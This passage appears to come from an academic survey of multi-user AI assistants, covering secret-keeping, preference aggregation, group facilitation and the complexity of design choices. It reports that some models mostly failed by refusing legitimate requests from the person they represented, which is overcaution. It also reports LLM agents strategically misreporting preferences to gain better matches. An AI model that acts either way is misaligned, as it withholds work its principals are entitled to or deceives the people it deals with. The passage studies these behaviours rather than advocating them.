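An assistant with several users may also have to keep one user's secrets from another. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested a related case in which 13 models act for one person while talking to someone with opposing interests, such as a buyer who wants to know a seller's lowest price. Nine models failed in at most 20 percent of cases, three failed in 53.6 to 75.3 percent, and the other fell in between. The three worst models rarely leaked anything and mostly failed by refusing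 legitimate requests from the person they were acting for. Better prompts and extra training reduced one kind of failure but increased the other.

Experiments on strategic lying are rarer. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), LLM agents reported their preferences to rules that matched them with partners. Under the Boston mechanism, which people can manipulate, the agents that misreported got better partners than they would have if everyone had been honest. The analysis was exploratory and the agents knew the others' preferences, but it suggests that an AI agent could work out a misleading strategy for the user it represents.

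A shared goal removes the incentive to lie, but it doesn't guarantee a good decision. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), an LLM facilitator led group members to share more information but had no significant effect on their decisions. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared a facilitator for the whole group with facilitators for individual members in an experiment where 414 participants had to choose the best candidate. The group facilitator was better at bringing out information about that candidate, while the individual facilitators were better at helping groups make the right choice from the little information they had.

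Someone also has to decide how to combine conflicting preferences. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) studies who has this authority when an LLM makes recommendations to a group. Suppose two people rate one restaurant 9 and 2, and both rate another 5. The first has the higher total, 11 against 10, but the second is better for the less satisfied person. A designer can choose either goal without making the computation much harder. When users only report their types, a linear program can maximise the smallest expected payoff instead of the total by adding one unknown in total and one constraint for each user (a derivation).

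### Does the worst case matter in practice?

One objection to the hardness results is that they describe games nobody would encounter. Conitzer and Sandholm's game encodes a logical formula, unlike the interactions among users of an office assistant. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) makes the general point that NP-hardness for one subclass of games may reveal very little about games outside it.

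Some practical results support this reply. *AssistanceZero* uses roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while most other work on one-human assistance games had used about ten or fewer. For games with conflicting goals, *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (2022) describes an algorithm that lists joint policies in order of welfare and checks whether the threat of punishment can stop players from deviating. In experiments, the algorithm found approximate equilibria with consistently high welfare, though it does not guarantee the best welfare. An alternative method did about as well when all players could reach their goals, but often did worse when only some could.

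However, the reply applies only to computational difficulty. In the clip game, incentives reduce welfare even though anyone can find the best truthful rule by hand. The reply also doesn't apply to the least-squares attack, which takes polynomial time in every case. For an assistant with a few users, incentives are therefore likely to cause trouble before computational complexity does.

### Choosing which problem to solve

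A designer can avoid solving the full game by restricting it, and can use different restrictions for different kinds of information. For example, an office assistant might read calendars directly with its users' permission, ask once for lasting preferences under a published rule, and send private recommendations about shared work. The table compares the main options for a fixed number of users who all see the state of the world, with a short horizon unless noted.

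| Design | Problem it creates | Complexity | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared objective: every user cares about total welfare | a POMDP for an imaginary coordinator | PSPACE-complete; polynomial if the number of types is also fixed (derived) | fails if users care more about themselves, because they may then mislead the robot |
| Report-only users: they state their types once and the robot does the rest under a fixed rule | a linear program | polynomial; NP-hard if the rule may not randomise | users' own work, and any welfare lost in keeping them honest |
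| Shared reports: everyone learns everyone's type | a game with nothing hidden | polynomial for some coarse correlated equilibrium; NP-hard for the best Nash equilibrium | privacy, and protection against false reports unless the types can be verified |
| Committed rule: users act, and the robot sends private recommendations | choosing the best rule that users will follow | known types: polynomial if small errors are allowed, even with no last step; private types: in EXP (derived) | the freedom to change course later |
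| Non-strategic users: the robot assumes a fixed link between types and behaviour | a POMDP for the robot | PSPACE-complete (derived) | protection against users who mislead it |
| Full strategic game: everyone acts in their own interest and nobody commits | finding an equilibrium | PPAD-hard for some Nash equilibrium; between PSPACE and exponential memory for a good one (derived) | any general method that is known to be fast, and any assurance that the equilibrium found is a good one |
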